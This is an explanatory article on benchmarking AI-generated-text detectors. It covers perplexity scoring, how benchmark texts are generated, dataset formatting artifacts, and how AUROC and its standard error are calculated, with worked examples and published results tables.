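# Benchmarking AI-text detectors with AUROC, and why their rankings change as new language models appear

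## What a detector does and what a benchmark compares

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, wrote a given passage. Teachers run detectors on homework, and editors run them on manuscripts. To compare detectors, researchers test them on the same collection of human and machine texts, called a benchmark, and publish a table of results, usually with one number per test, the AUROC. The table can only cover language models that existed when the researchers compiled it. Developers keep releasing new models, and a detector that ranks first one year can rank much lower the next.

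### Token probabilities and perplexity

Many detectors use the probabilities that language models compute when they write. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Anyone with access to these probabilities can also feed in a passage that someone else wrote and look up the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it.

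In an invented example, a language model reads "add" and gives "salt" a probability of 0.1 as the next token. It then gives "and" a probability of 0.5 after "add salt", and "pepper" 0.8 after "add salt and". The probability of the three tokens together is the product, 0.04. Over a whole essay, such products become too small to handle, so researchers add the logarithms instead. Here the natural logarithms are −2.30, −0.69 and −0.22, and their sum, −3.22, is the log probability of "salt and pepper" given "add". The sum drops with every extra token, which would make any long text look improbable, so detectors usually divide it by the number of tokens. In this example, that gives an average of −1.07.

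Perplexity is this average with its sign flipped and the logarithm undone:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i* | all earlier tokens) )

where N is the number of tokens. For the salt and pepper it comes to about 2.9, roughly as if the model had faced a choice among three equally likely tokens at each step. Put "regret" in place of "pepper", at a probability of 0.0001, and the perplexity jumps to about 58.

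Machine text tends to have low perplexity because of how the software picks tokens. Most systems choose mainly from the tokens the model ranks as most likely, since this seems necessary for fluent output (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019, *GLTR*). Gehrmann and colleagues compared samples from OpenAI's GPT-2 and articles from an automated newspaper system with children's books, newspaper reports and scientific abstracts. The human texts used words from outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often, though the comparison was small, with 50 articles from each of six sources. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, suggest that the gap arises because a language model reproduces the collective writing habits of many people, while a single writer chooses words to fit a meaning and has no particular reason to prefer the likely ones.

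Low perplexity is only a clue about authorship. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) gives the example of a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is equally predictable whoever typed it. Published books can also have low perplexity, because passages from a language model's training data tend to be unusually predictable to that model, as the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). That may be why one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage that the science blogger Janelle Shane wrote herself for a 2019 book.

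### From a score to a verdict

Researchers usually treat detection as a two-way classification, with each text either human-written or machine-written. Mixed texts, which a person drafted and a model polished or the reverse, fit this badly. A detector computes a score, higher when the text looks more machine-written, and labels the text as machine-written if the score is above a threshold. In the simplest case the score is the average log probability per token. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the most common approach among detectors that need no training of their own.

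The detector's operator chooses the threshold and can change it without changing the scores. A higher threshold lowers both the false positive rate, which is the share of human texts wrongly flagged, and the true positive rate, which is the share of machine texts caught. For example, OpenAI set the threshold for the web version of its January 2023 classifier to keep false positives low. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

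A different threshold would have produced a different pair of percentages from the same scores, so such pairs are awkward for comparing detectors. AUROC avoids this problem by covering all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.

### Whose probabilities, and whose examples

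The generator is the model that wrote the machine texts in a test, and the scoring model is the model whose probabilities a detector uses. The two may be the same. Researchers call a setting white-box if the detector can obtain the generator's own probabilities for a text. Bao and colleagues include cases where the detector gets these probabilities from a company's online service and cannot see the model's internals. In 2023, OpenAI's service returned such probabilities for GPT-3 but not for ChatGPT.

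In the black-box setting, the detector has to score text with a model other than the one that generated it. This relies on the assumption that text from one language model is predictable to another because they all learned from vast amounts of human writing. It works, but less well than scoring with the generator itself. Bao and colleagues tested DetectGPT, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, on texts from five openly available generators. The average AUROC was 0.9554 when each generator scored its own texts and 0.8736 when GPT-Neo 2.7B scored all of them. A teacher or editor with a text of unknown origin is nearly always in the black-box position. Some papers use the term differently, however. *Variation is the Key* (2026) reserves "black-box" for detectors that use no probabilities from any model, so a result under that heading may come from a quite different kind of detector.

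Detectors also differ in whether they learn from labelled examples. A zero-shot detector takes its statistics from an existing language model, without training on texts labelled "human" or "machine". A trained detector is a classifier fitted to thousands or millions of such texts. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) calls the two kinds "training-free" and "training-based", and other papers say "supervised" for "trained". The best-known early trained detector came from OpenAI in 2019. Its researchers tuned RoBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than write it, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. The detector recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy.

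A trained detector does best on the kind of material it learned from. When Mitchell and colleagues compared OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors with DetectGPT, the two approaches performed about equally well on English news, but the RoBERTa detectors did much worse on medical answers and failed completely on German. Zero-shot detectors are not trained on examples, so they should transfer better to new material, but their results depend on the scoring model and on whether the generator still favours words to which that model assigns high probability. Both kinds still have difficulty with new material, and *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), in its review of the field, lists unfamiliar generators and changes of subject matter among the conditions under which existing detectors struggle.

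### How to read a results table

Most papers on detection report their results in a table with a row for each detector and a column for each combination of generator and domain (the kind of writing). Bao and colleagues, for example, tested detectors on ChatGPT and GPT-4, using human texts from three domains: news articles, stories, and answers to biomedical questions. Each generator produced 150 texts per domain, working from the opening words of a human text or, for the biomedical answers, from the question. The table below shows AUROC, rounded to three decimals, for some of the detectors they tested.

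| Detector | ChatGPT: news | ChatGPT: stories | ChatGPT: medical | ChatGPT: average | GPT-4: news | GPT-4: stories | GPT-4: medical | GPT-4: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base (trained) | 0.915 | 0.708 | 0.619 | 0.747 | 0.678 | 0.507 | 0.531 | 0.572 |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 0.995 | 0.929 | 0.880 | 0.935 | 0.982 | 0.826 | 0.848 | 0.885 |
| Average log probability (zero-shot) | 0.958 | 0.974 | 0.878 | 0.936 | 0.798 | 0.855 | 0.810 | 0.821 |
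| DetectGPT (zero-shot) | 0.842 | 0.881 | 0.744 | 0.822 | 0.566 | 0.622 | 0.681 | 0.623 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (zero-shot) | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.902 | 0.962 | 0.907 | 0.961 | 0.850 | 0.906 |

The three zero-shot rows are black-box results, with GPT-Neo 2.7B as the scoring model. Each column compares the detectors on one kind of text. Fast-DetectGPT, which the paper introduces, has the best average for both generators, though GPTZero scores higher on news. Each row shows how one detector's score changes with the text. Every detector in the table has a lower average on GPT-4 than on ChatGPT, and the RoBERTa detector, trained on GPT-2, scores close to chance on GPT-4's stories.

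On the five openly available generators, in the white-box setting, DetectGPT easily beat the plain average log probability, with an AUROC of 0.9554 to 0.8683. On ChatGPT, where GPT-Neo did the scoring, the simpler method won by 0.9364 to 0.8223. Both the generator and the access to its probabilities changed between these tests, so the two results alone can't show which change caused the reversal. In the same paper's GPT-3 results, GPT-Neo also did the scoring, but DetectGPT stayed narrowly ahead, 0.7750 to 0.7490. Losing the generator's own probabilities therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, and something about ChatGPT's writing, or how the researchers prompted it, probably hurt DetectGPT more than the simpler method.

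Detectors don't always score lower on newer models. GPTZero's AUROC was 0.5038 on GPT-3, about the same as guessing, and 0.9348 on the newer ChatGPT.

### From GPT-2 to the classroom

Detection became an active research subject in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, out of concern about misuse. In May of that year, OpenAI published samples of GPT-2 output and a simple trained detector. GLTR, released in June, coloured each word of a text according to how highly GPT-2 or another model ranked it. In a trial, the colours raised the share of texts that 35 students judged correctly from 54% to 72%. ChatGPT made fluent machine text widely available in late 2022. DetectGPT followed in January 2023, and the much faster Fast-DetectGPT later that year. Detection also became a business. The plagiarism-checking company Turnitin added an AI detector to its service in April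 2023 and reported checking more than 200 million papers within a year (Turnitin, 2024).

In a 2025 national survey, 43% of American public school teachers of grades six to twelve reported using AI-text detectors, according to an article in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Turnitin's detector now finds at least some evidence of AI writing in half of the student work it checks, according to Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026), though that figure is only as accurate as the detector. Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their Turnitin contracts, according to Luckhurst's *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (2026). Publishers, by contrast, seem to be turning to detectors. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) describes publishing houses relying on the commercial detector Pangram to vet manuscripts,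 and a prize-winning short story that Pangram flagged almost in full, though its author says he wrote all of it.

People who rely on detectors in this way are usually judging text from models newer than the ones in any published comparison. This was already a concern in 2019, when OpenAI's simple detector identified text from the smallest GPT-2 with 88% accuracy and text from the largest with 74%, where guessing would give 50%. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports that detectors trained on the smaller models' output also did worse on the larger models. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it predicted that detection would keep getting harder as models grew. GPTZero's results on GPT-3 and ChatGPT show that the trend has been less regular than OpenAI predicted. It remains unclear how well a detector's rank in a table like the one above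 predicts its performance on text from models released after the table was finished.

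## How the test texts are made: news, stories, encyclopedia passages and answers to questions

Half of the texts in a detector benchmark are ones people wrote for other purposes, and researchers generate the other half with a language model. They choose the model, give it something to write about and set how it picks its words. Each choice can make the texts easier or harder to detect, so an AUROC depends partly on decisions that results tables rarely show.

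### The 30-token recipe

Mitchell and colleagues tested DetectGPT with a recipe that Bao and colleagues reused for Fast-DetectGPT, and that later papers still follow with changes:

1. Take a dataset of human writing and draw between 150 and 500 texts from it.
2. Cut each text after its first 30 tokens, usually about a sentence.
3. Give that opening to the generator and let it write on.
4. Bring the human and machine texts to similar lengths.
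5. Score equal numbers of both with each detector and calculate the AUROC.

Bao and colleagues took one of their openings from a news report about an army major accused of driving at up to 95mph in bad weather. The generator gets only this opening and invents the rest. Because every machine text starts from the opening of a human one, the two sets cover the same subjects, so a detector can't separate them by topic.

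Cost often limits the number of texts. Mitchell and colleagues used 500 per dataset for generators they could run themselves, but only 150 for GPT-3 and another commercial model, to limit fees. The method also leaves a little human writing in the machine texts. When Bao and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, the models were supposed to begin each reply with the human-written opening they were given, which makes up roughly a tenth of a 200-word text.

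### What the dataset names mean

Other researchers built the usual datasets for other tasks, so the names are misleading. XSum, short for "Extreme Summarization", pairs BBC news articles with short summaries. Most detection papers use the articles as the human texts and involve no summarising, though a reader who sees "XSum" at the head of a column may think the detectors were judging summaries.

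| Dataset | Original purpose | Human texts in a detection test | What the generator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Summarising news | BBC articles | First 30 tokens of the article |
| SQuAD | Answering questions about a passage | The Wikipedia passages | First 30 tokens of the passage |
| WritingPrompts | Writing stories from a suggested idea | Stories by Reddit users | First 30 tokens of the text |
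| PubMedQA | Answering biomedical research questions | Long answers by experts | The question |

Detection researchers use the Wikipedia passages in SQuAD but not its more than 100,000 questions. Mitchell and colleagues used these passages to represent academic essays, XSum to represent fake news, and WritingPrompts to represent creative-writing homework. They also used English and German text from WMT16, a translation dataset, without translating it. Only PubMedQA keeps its original form, with a question as the prompt and an expert's answer as the human text.

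The table describes the original method, but other papers use the same datasets differently. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (David, 2026), a University of Waterloo thesis, used the XSum summaries as prompts, so the generators expanded each summary into an article. Two papers can therefore report AUROCs "on XSum" that were measured on quite different machine texts.

### From continuing a text to following instructions

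Models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 suit continuation because they extend whatever text they receive. ChatGPT and its successors respond to instructions, so researchers have to write instructions for them. Bao and colleagues asked GPT-3 for plain continuations but told ChatGPT and GPT-4 to act as a professional news, fiction or technical writer, so the prompts changed along with the generator.

Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, tested the effect of the instruction separately from that of the generator. They had OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, write from the same human openings twice, once from the bare opening and once with the opening wrapped in an instruction suited to the dataset. The detectors never saw the instruction. Several recent zero-shot detectors, including Fast-DetectGPT, did much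 worse on the instructed texts. The generator and the human texts were the same both times, so the instruction must have caused the drop.

Giving the models instructions also changed the order of the detectors. On bare continuations, Fast-DetectGPT and similar methods beat older statistics that come from a single scoring model. On instructed texts from five generators, averaged over seven datasets, Fast-DetectGPT reached an AUROC of only 0.588. Entropy, an older statistic that measures how uncertain the scoring model is at each token, reached 0.812. Wang and colleagues had an interest in showing that existing detectors fail, because they were introducing their own, which came first with 0.871. But people nearly always give chat models instructions, so a benchmark made of bare continuations probably overstates how well Fast-DetectGPT works in practice.

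Many newer test sets give the generator only an assignment, without the opening of a human text. David used the title for scientific articles, the Reddit prompt for stories and the summary for news, with an instruction describing the task, and aimed for a length similar to the human text's. The eight generators ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) to Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025). Most of the OpenAI models had about 4,000 labelled texts per domain, but GPT-4.1 had 667 and each Anthropic model had 800. The Anthropic tests also left out news, so any difference between the two companies' results may partly reflect the kinds of writing tested.

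An assignment lets the model choose the content and structure, so its own patterns can show more than in a continuation. Rewriting leaves it the least freedom. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a paper on academic publishing, separates collections of human and model texts from those in which a model edits, paraphrases, summarises or expands human writing. Rewritten texts are closer to the way many people work, but they mix human and model writing and so don't fit well under either label. For this reason Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, left rewritten texts out of their audit of scientific test sets and kept only those that a model wrote from a title or prompt.

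### Temperature, top-k and top-p

The software that runs a generator can adjust the model's probabilities before it picks each token. Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. There are three common adjustments:

- Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. With *T* = 0.8, the four become about 0.55, 0.29, 0.12 and 0.03.
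- Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* likeliest tokens. With *k* = 2, the first two remain, at 0.625 and 0.375.
- Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds *p*. With *p* = 0.9, the first three remain.

A temperature below 1 and both kinds of cut-off favour tokens the model already ranks highly, which are the tokens most zero-shot detectors look for. Mitchell and colleagues measured the effect on texts from five generators, with each generator scoring its own texts. The table gives the average AUROC.

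| Detector | Sampling | XSum | SQuAD | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | Unadjusted | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Average log probability | Top-k, *k* = 40 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Average log probability | Top-p, *p* = 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| DetectGPT | Unadjusted | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| DetectGPT | Top-k, *k* = 40 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DetectGPT | Top-p, *p* = 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

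The simpler detector gained the most because DetectGPT had little room to improve. On news, DetectGPT's lead shrank from 0.14 with unadjusted sampling to 0.06 with top-p, and on stories it disappeared. If the paper had used only top-p, DetectGPT would have looked like a much smaller advance.

Bao and colleagues set the temperature to 0.8 for ChatGPT and GPT-4 to encourage unpredictable and varied writing. But any temperature below 1 makes token choices more predictable than sampling from the model's unadjusted probabilities, so this setting probably made their texts slightly easier to detect. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that more random sampling made detection harder for every detector they tried.

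### The larger collections

The 30-token recipe gives a few hundred texts per test, which is enough to evaluate a zero-shot detector but too few to train a classifier. Larger collections can be used for both evaluation and training. HC3, an early one, contains human and ChatGPT answers to questions, and its makers used it to train a detector based on RoBERTa.

*MGTBench* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used three sets of 1,000 human texts: student essays, WritingPrompts stories, and Reuters articles by 50 journalists. Six generators, including ChatGPT and Claude, each wrote a counterpart to every human text, for a total of up to 18,000 machine texts. The prompts asked for the same length as the human text, rounded to the nearest 100 words. The Reuters articles came without headlines, so the makers of the underlying data had ChatGPT write them. ChatGPT also wrote the essay prompts, so every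 generator worked from ChatGPT's wording for both the essays and the news articles.

M4 covers several domains, languages and generators, and includes peer reviews and abstracts from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. A 2024 competition for detection systems built on M4, and a 2025 competition added newer generators such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Each version reused human texts from the previous one, along with any faults in them.

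*DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,800 human texts from each of four domains: arXiv abstracts, XSum news, WritingPrompts stories and Yelp reviews. Its machine texts were generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2 70B. Only 11,200 of the 134,400 machine texts came from direct prompts. Most of the others imitate human revision, spelling mistakes and other changes that a text may go through before anyone checks it. On the directly prompted texts, trained detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.994 and zero-shot detectors 0.777. When the researchers tested the detectors on each generator's texts, using a mixture of domains and altered texts, the zero-shot average fell to 0.586.

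Wu and colleagues took only human texts released before ChatGPT, to avoid labeling machine writing as human. The human half of such a benchmark therefore reflects how people wrote years ago. Old public texts are also likely to be in the training data of newer scoring models, which can lower the texts' perplexity. The machine half goes out of date too, and *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* makes the general point that fixed collections do so as models, prompts and people's editing habits change.

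### TSM-Bench and the problem with generic prompts

Most of these collections rely on short assignments such as "write a news article with this headline". Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) call the results generic texts and argue that they are unlike what people produce with a model's help. Their benchmark, *TSM-Bench*, is based on how Wikipedia editors use language models, which other researchers had surveyed. Its four tasks are writing the opening paragraph of a section, continuing a paragraph that a person began, summarising an article to make its introduction, and rewriting a biased passage in neutral language.

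The prompts contain much more than a headline. For an opening paragraph, GPT-4o turned the human paragraph into a list of questions that the paragraph answers. The generator then received those questions, relevant passages from a web search and a word limit, so its paragraph covered much the same facts at a similar length. In a trial on English paragraphs, the fuller prompt raised ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the human version, from 0.18 to 0.47. Six generators each wrote counterparts to 25,485 human texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese, for a total of 152,910 machine texts. Quaremba and colleagues tested twelve detectors on the benchmark.

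The first experiment tested four ready-made detectors on English texts by GPT-4o. They labelled 92% to 98% of texts correctly when the prompt was simply to write a Wikipedia article on a given title, but only 47% to 73% on the four editing tasks, where guessing gives 50%. A badly placed threshold could explain part of this drop, but probably not most of it. A second experiment covered all six generators and used the best threshold for each zero-shot detector on each task. Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that compares two models' predictions, still labelled only 52% to 60% of English texts correctly.

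Trained detectors did better when the researchers fitted them to each task. They averaged between about 80% and 92% on every task except rewritten single sentences, where they stayed near 65%. The generator's instructions were to change as little as possible when rewriting, so a sentence correctly labelled as machine-written could consist almost entirely of human wording. Low scores on that task may reflect the labels as much as the detectors.

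To test transfer between kinds of text, Quaremba and colleagues trained mDeBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on one kind of English text at a time and tested it on the others. GPT-4o generated the AI texts. The figures are percentages of texts labelled correctly.

| Trained on | Editing tasks | Generic Wikipedia | Generic news | Generic reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing tasks | 90.7 | 92.8 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
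| Generic Wikipedia | 50.2 | 100.0 | 79.7 | 61.0 |
| Generic news | 68.2 | 81.5 | 100.0 | 72.8 |
| Generic reviews | 73.3 | 72.3 | 88.0 | 99.3 |

The detector trained on editing tasks worked on all four kinds of text, including news and reviews, which it had not been trained on. The detector trained on generic Wikipedia articles scored perfectly on that kind of text but no better than chance on the editing tasks, though both kinds of text came from Wikipedia. The pattern was weaker in Vietnamese, where the detector trained on generic Wikipedia text scored 75.8% on the editing tasks.

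To find out why, the researchers calculated SHAP values, which estimate how much each token affects a classifier's prediction. The detector trained on generic articles relied most heavily on "==" and "#", which mark section headings. It had learned to use the texts' formatting, and the shorter editing texts had little of it.

### Clues left by formatting and length

A detector can exploit such marks only if researchers leave them in the data. Voznyuk and Grabovoy looked for more of them in ten sets of scientific texts from six published collections. They fitted a simple classifier to 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the rates of commas, digits and line breaks, and gave it no information about which words a text contained. They scored it by macro-F1, where 1 is perfect and giving every text the same label scores 0.333 if the two classes are the same size. On the three sets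 of arXiv abstracts, all from M4 and its successors, the classifier scored between 0.951 and 0.997. The best score from the three proper detectors tried on the same sets was 0.868.

The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a typical line of 76 characters. The machine abstracts came from the generators' online services and mostly had no line breaks. In M4, every human abstract also contained a double space, compared with 2.2% of the machine ones. On the 2024 competition's abstracts, checking for a double space separates human from machine text with about 99% accuracy. The 2025 version removed the difference in double spaces, but 90.6% of its human abstracts still had line breaks, compared with 26.3% of the machine ones.

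These clues also distort comparisons between detectors. RoBERTa's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, keeps line breaks, while DeBERTa-v3's discards them. Trained on M4's abstracts, RoBERTa scored 0.996 and DeBERTa 0.687. That gap is a misleading measure of how well they recognise machine writing. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy took the RoBERTa detectors trained on the arXiv sets and tested them on four collections without the formatting clue, every detector fell to 0.333 because it labelled all the texts the same way. Making spacing, line breaks, quotation marks and dashes uniform before training raised the average on those four collections to 0.652 and lowered the scores on the arXiv sets by 0.225.

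Detectors already in public use can have the same weakness. Voznyuk and Grabovoy rewrapped machine-written abstracts to look like the human ones, without changing a word, and ran them through the RoBERTa detector trained on HC3. As a control, they reformatted the same abstracts in the usual machine style. The human-style wrapping reversed between 42% and 58% more of the detector's correct verdicts than the control did. RADAR, a detector trained against a program that paraphrases text to escape detection, was almost unaffected on average. The paper introducing RAID, a large benchmark, found a similar clue in the numbered lists of machine-written recipes but estimated that its effect was small.

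Length can also help distinguish human texts from generated ones. In *OpenTuringBench* (2025), human texts average 512 words with a standard deviation of 334, while texts by Google's Gemma average 342 with a standard deviation of 53. Llama and Mistral texts are nearly as uniform in length, so a very short or very long text in that collection is probably human. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found length to be a weak clue in eight of their ten sets, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.67. But their test could have missed a pattern like this one, because an AUROC for length measures only whether longer texts tend to belong to one class. It can stay near 0.5 when human texts are both the shortest and the longest.

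Researchers control length in several ways. The simplest is to give a word count in the prompt, as MGTBench does. Wu and colleagues cut their texts at sentence boundaries, sorted the pieces into bands 20 words wide, up to 360 words, and drew 900 from each band. David's trained detectors score passages of at most 256 tokens, so they receive longer texts in pieces.

David also removed the standard phrases that introduce some generated texts, removed quotation marks around whole texts, and made character encoding and spacing uniform. Otherwise, a detector could learn to recognise a chat model's introductory remark, which anyone handing in the text would delete. This cleaning removes differences caused by how researchers collected the texts and leaves real differences in style. In two collections of scientific abstracts where formatting revealed almost nothing about which texts were generated,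 Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that a classifier based on word frequencies still scored at least 0.99, with or without the cleaning.

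## How AUROC is calculated and how precise it is

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. For eight texts, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### Building the curve

Suppose a detector gives four human texts the scores 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6, and four machine texts the scores 0.7, 1.5, 2.2 and 3.0. With the threshold above 3.0, the detector flags nothing. As the threshold drops, the detector flags one more text at a time, starting with the highest-scoring text.

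| Threshold | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.55 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. It moves up by 0.25 when the threshold passes a machine text and right by 0.25 when it passes a human text. The area under the curve therefore consists of four vertical strips, one for each human text, each 0.25 wide. Their heights are 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, so the total area is 0.25 × 3.25 = 0.8125.

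The height of each strip is the share of machine texts that score higher than that human text. The strip for the human text at 1.6 has height 0.5 because two of the four machine texts, at 2.2 and 3.0, score higher. The total area of the strips equals the share of machine-human pairs in which the machine text scores higher. The human texts at 1.6, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 score below 2, 3, 4 and 4 machine texts, which makes 13 of the 16 pairs, or 0.8125. The detector misorders the other three pairs, scoring the human text at 1.6 above the machine texts at 0.7 and 1.5, and the human text at 0.9 above the machine text at 0.7.

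The two calculations agree for any number of texts, whatever the spread of the scores. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this to radiologists, who were using ROC curves to compare scanners. They also pointed out that the share of correctly ordered pairs is the Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians already used to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. With *m* machine texts and *n* human texts,

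AUROC = (1 / (*m* × *n*)) × Σ S(machine text, human text)

where the sum runs over all pairs, and S is 1 if the machine text scores higher, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 if the human text scores higher.

Ties are common with some commercial detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and on matching passages from each of four generators. GPTZero's false positive rate was 0.0071 at every threshold tested from 0.1 to 0.9, so almost no human passage can have scored between those values. When nearly all scores sit at the two ends of the scale, the ROC curve has only one corner and the area under it is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, so AUROC adds almost nothing to a single pair of error rates. For Amazon reviews by Claude Opus 4, GPTZero's miss rate of 5% and false positive rate of 2.4% give 0.963, close to the reported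 AUROC of 0.9625.

### Why researchers prefer it

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score leaves it unchanged, so researchers can compare a detector that outputs a percentage with one whose scores have no fixed range.

Because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it can stay high when a detector's accuracy falls on unfamiliar text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) describes a DeBERTa detector trained on HC3's questions and answers and tested on a different question-and-answer collection, ELI5. It labelled only 57.3% of the new texts correctly, but its AUROC was 0.876. It still scored most machine texts above most human ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place for the new material. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) reports the same problem with a RoBERTa detector on Wikipedia text, where the AUROC was 0.908 and the default threshold of 0.5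 fitted badly. Readers need both accuracy and AUROC to see that the DeBERTa detector had learned something useful but did little better than chance at its default threshold.

Measures that need a threshold can also produce strange rankings. In *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 14 detectors on 32,000 texts, half written by people and half by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3. For each detector they chose the threshold with the largest gap between the true and false positive rates. DetectGPT had the highest AUROC, 0.742, but the lowest F1, 0.626. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and precision, the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector had the lowest AUROC, 0.421, but its F1, 0.665, was higher than DetectGPT's. Labelling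 every text in this benchmark machine-written would give an F1 of 0.667, so the RoBERTa detector probably flagged nearly everything.

Class balance, the proportion of human to machine texts, doesn't affect AUROC either. In the eight-text example, a threshold of 1.0 flags three machine texts and one human text, so 75% of the flagged texts are machine-written. With ten times as many human texts and the same scores, the detector would flag three machine texts and ten human ones, and only 23% of the flagged texts would be machine-written. The true and false positive rates would still be 0.75 and 0.25, so the ROC curve would not change. MedCalc, a maker of statistics software, notes that the ROC curves of medical tests likewise don't depend on how common a disease is. *C-ReD* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese texts, describes AUROC as especially informative when the classes are unequal in size or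 the texts come from an unfamiliar domain. But because AUROC doesn't reflect class balance, it is a poor guide to how many accusations will be false in a course where few students use a language model. For that, a reader needs the detection rate at a low false positive rate.

### Values below 0.5

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score human texts higher than machine texts. Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of *A* into 1 − *A*, so 0.19 is stronger evidence of a difference between the two kinds of text than 0.60 is. Bao and colleagues report 0.1902 for entropy on ChatGPT's stories, counting high entropy as a sign of machine writing. Counting low entropy instead would have given 0.8098.

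Researchers have to choose which direction of a detector's score indicates AI text before they see the results, because users don't know which texts are AI-written. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) chose it in advance in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, and the plain log-probability detector had an AUROC of 0.028 on texts by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 0.783 on texts by the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Reversing the scores would have raised the first AUROC to 0.972 but lowered the second to 0.217.

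### The standard error

The texts in a test are a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different AUROC. The standard error measures how far the result typically strays from the value that an unlimited supply of similar texts would give. Hanley and McNeil's formula for it, with *A* for the AUROC, is

SE = √( [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(Q₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(Q₂ − *A*²)] / (*m* × *n*) )

Q₁ is the chance that two random machine texts both outscore one random human text, and Q₂ is the chance that one random machine text outscores two random human texts. Researchers can estimate both from the scores. For planning a test, Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations Q₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and Q₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). These formulas come from one particular shape of score distribution, but the standard error hardly changed when Hanley and McNeil tried other shapes.

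With 150 texts of each kind and an AUROC of 0.90, Q₁ is about 0.818, Q₂ is about 0.853, and the standard error is 0.018. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from about 0.86 to 0.94. The standard error would be only 0.002 if the 22,500 pairs were independent, but each text appears in 150 of them, so the detector can rank one unusually machine-like human text wrongly in many pairs.

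The same approximations give these standard errors for other tests:

| AUROC | 150 texts of each kind | 500 of each kind | 2,000 of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.033 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 0.75 | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Halving the standard error of an AUROC takes four times as many texts. Scores near 1 are more precise, but their confidence intervals are lopsided because an AUROC can't go above 1.

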